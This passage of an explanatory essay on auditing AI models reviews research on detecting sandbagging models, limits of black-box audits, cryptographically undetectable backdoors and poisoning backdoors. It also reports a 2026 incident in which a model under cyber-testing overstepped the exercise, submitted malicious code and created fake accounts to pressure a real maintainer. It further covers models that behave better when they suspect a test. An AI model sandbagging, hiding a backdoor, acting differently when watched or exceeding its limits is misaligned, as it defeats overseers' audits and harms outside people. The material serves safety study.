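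The team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes, which are simple classifiers that check the activations for signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Calling every model harmless would have given three right answers. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms.

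In a second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificial sandbaggers may be easier to restore than models that hide abilities to pursue their own goals.

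### Whether auditors need more than outputs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outputs can reveal a model's faults but cannot show that it has none. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and Moore had already proved that no finite experiment on a black box can rule out every other behaviour. Casper and colleagues argue that understanding a model's insides could provide evidence that it lacks faults, as well as evidence that it has them.

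Their example is a model that might adapt its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor with only outputs can look for differences between answers. With internal access, the auditor can test whether a classifier can predict the user's politics from the activations. If it can't, the model is unlikely to adjust its answers in this way. If it can, the auditor learns much less, because a model may represent a fact without using it, as many of the tools in *Pando* showed.

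Internal access also lets auditors calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. They can retrain the model to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show, and test it without its surrounding filters. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have training data and development records. To reduce the risk of leaks, auditors could run their tests on the developer's computers or work at its offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

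*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box audits because they test how a system actually behaves, work on any design, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when auditors need more.

The later experiments partly support this reply, because varied prompts found more planted secrets and behaviours than current internal tools did. Even Casper and colleagues accepted that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. But an auditor with internal access can still send prompts, so the extra access cannot reduce what they can find. In the sandbagging game, the most effective method was training, which requires more than query access. It is also unclear whether these comparisons apply to faults that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points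 out that researchers plant behaviours with narrow training, and that results can depend heavily on how they do it.

### A backdoor that queries cannot find

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company could add a backdoor, a secret mechanism that reverses the decision when someone makes a particular small change to an application. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the bank may have no feasible way to discover the backdoor by testing.

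Their proof uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can calculate a signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot feasibly forge one. The altered network checks whether one part of the application is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the network reverses its decision. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original network.

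The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two networks differ. If a signature has 256 binary digits and only one is valid for a given message, a random guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. Rejewski could avoid such a search because the Enigma messages contained patterns, but a secure signature scheme leaves no patterns that anyone can feasibly use. Even seeing other people's altered applications would not help the bank make a new one.

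The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe they do, but nobody has proved it. Under this assumption, someone can add such a backdoor to a model trained by any procedure, and no polynomial-time auditor who can only send queries will detect it.

Someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, as Alex recognised MD5 in Jane Street's puzzle, but still could not feasibly find an input that activates it. Goldwasser and colleagues also hide the backdoor in two simple types of network with one hidden layer, even from an auditor who has all the weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Detecting this would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible, so white-box access does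 not guarantee detection either.

These theorems concern backdoors that someone builds deliberately. They do not show that ordinary training creates backdoors, or that the faults it does create are equally hard to find. The white-box result also depends on the first layer's weights staying random, whereas developers normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. If an auditor does not trust the developers of an ordinary model, passing any feasible number of tests cannot rule out a backdoor.

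Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that one common type of backdoor cannot be this well hidden. The attacker only adds labelled examples to the training data, and the model learns from them which inputs should trigger the backdoor. The attacker can therefore only install a rule that the model can learn from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can learn that rule by running the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. The defender still needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the theorem gives no method for finding them.

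### Models that recognise a test

At a given setting, an Enigma lit the same lamp for a given key whether a German operator or a Polish analyst pressed it. A language model's weights don't change during a test either, but the test's text may differ from what the model sees in real use. If the model can distinguish the two, its good behaviour in tests may not carry over.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 provided evidence of this problem. The institute was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability on a simulated network, and the model had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake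 accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

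| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0 percent |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but in their written reasoning they also considered far more often that the task might be a test of their alignment, or whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 percent of runs. Anthropic may have made the newer models better behaved, or they may have held back because they suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine which.

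They noticed the problem because they could read the models' full reasoning. An investigator who saw only the actions would have seen attacks almost disappear and might have attributed this to better training. The reasoning is not conclusive either, because a model can describe its own steps incorrectly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it added 36 and 59.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have behaved differently if it had believed the people it attacked were real, though its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

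Asking a model a direct question can give a different result from giving it a task. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They added facts to Mythos 5's notes showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With enough of these additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet with as many as 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the notes also included an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

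In this case, an auditor who relied on the model's answers would have thought it safer than it was. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.
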